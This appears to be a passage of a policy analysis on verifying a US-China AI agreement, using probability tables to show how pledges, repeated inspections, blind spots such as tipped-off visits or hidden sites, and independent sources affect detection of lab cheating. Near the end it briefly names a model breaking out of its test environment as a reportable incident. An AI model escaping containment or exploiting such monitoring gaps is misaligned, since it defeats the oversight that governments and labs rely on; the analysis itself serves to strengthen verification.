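Suppose a foreign analyst thinks there is a 40% chance that a particular lab will run dangerous-capability evaluations before every release. Then the lab signs a pledge to do so. How far the forecast should move depends on who else would have signed. If *a* is the chance that a lab which will comply signs, and *b* the chance that a lab which won't comply signs anyway, the new forecast is

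P(complies | signed) = 0.4*a* / (0.4*a* + 0.6*b*).

| How the lab came to sign | *a* | *b* | Forecast after signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials summon the whole industry | 95% | 95% | 40% |
| Labs choose whether to sign | 60% | 30% | 57% |
| Signing means letting inspectors in | 60% | 10% | 80% |

The pledge in the first row has no predictive value, which is roughly what happened with the 34 platforms in 2021. The voluntary pledge of December 2024 might belong in the second row, or lower, since signing it did not predict how the labs behaved afterwards. The third row gives the largest change because a lab that means to cheat has a reason not to sign. The same calculation applies to governments. If Beijing would publish a rule whether or not it planned to exempt a lab, *a* and *b* are equal and foreigners learn nothing about that lab from the rule.

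Now suppose a lab is cheating, and each inspection has a 20% chance of catching it. If the inspections are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of *n* visits succeeds is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. Informal control can break that independence. A friendly official might warn the lab before every visit, or the forbidden work might happen at a site that no inspector knows about. If there is a 30% chance of such a blind spot, the chance of detection becomes

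0.7 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ).

| Inspections | No blind spot | 30% chance of a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 14% |
| 4 | 59% | 41% |
| 10 | 89% | 62% |
| 20 | 99% | 69% |

However many visits inspectors make, their chance of exposing the cheating never exceeds 70%, and going from ten visits to twenty adds only seven points. If the government instead keeps to ten visits and adds an independent source, such as satellite analysts or whistleblowers, the overall chance rises from 62% to about 74%. This assumes that the second source has a 30% chance of exposing the cheating whether or not the blind spot exists. A fairly poor second method therefore adds more than ten extra inspections, which is the case for the separate layers that Baker and colleagues propose.

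The possible blind spot also makes a clean record weaker evidence of compliance. An analyst who starts with a 30% suspicion of cheating should lower it to about 4% after ten clean visits if there is no blind spot, but only to about 14% if there may be one. Repeated visits also increase the risk of falsely accusing an honest lab. If each visit has a 2% chance of a false alarm, an honest lab has an 18% chance of at least one over ten visits, so the agreement needs a calm way to investigate accusations before anyone acts on them.

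A run of 10²⁶ calculations would take 290 days on 10,000 H200s, long enough for about ten monthly inspections. With 100,000 chips it would take 29 days, and inspectors would have time for only one visit. The more chips a country has, the more an agreement must rely on devices that record continuously.

### Checks on American labs

China would have as much reason to ask for all this in the United States. In June 2026, Washington restricted access to Anthropic's two most advanced models through an order to one company, not through a general rule about frontier models that Beijing could have read in advance. A government that can make a lab withdraw a model this way can presumably also ask a lab to keep one running, or to secretly share it with the military.

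Chinese officials therefore face the same problem of secret exemptions. If Congress passed a law limiting training compute, they could read it, but they would still want to know whether a defence agency had arranged for one lab to exceed the limit. American courts and newspapers make such an arrangement harder to hide for long, and a lab could sue, but courts and newspapers see less of classified work than of any other part of American AI.

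One remedy would be a clause requiring each government to write down any instruction to a covered lab that affects the lab's duties under the agreement, and to send the other side a copy. An unwritten instruction would then violate the agreement even if the lab never acted on it. Officials could still give unwritten instructions, but an engineer or a whistleblower would have a specific violation to report, and the lab could cite the clause as a reason to refuse.

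The United States is also a long way from accepting mutual inspection. Trump's reason for refusing to cooperate, that a leader does not "open it up", applies equally to letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres, some of which also serve the Pentagon. It would be easier to start with chips in other countries. Beijing already requires most licensed H200s to stay outside the mainland, and a host government that trusts neither side could count them and publish the total.

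The incident channel could also be a start if the two governments defined what they must report, such as a model breaking out of its test environment or a theft of weights. Each report would give the other side a date and a company to compare with its own intelligence, and a missing report would be informative if the incident later leaked. Trump and Xi are due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
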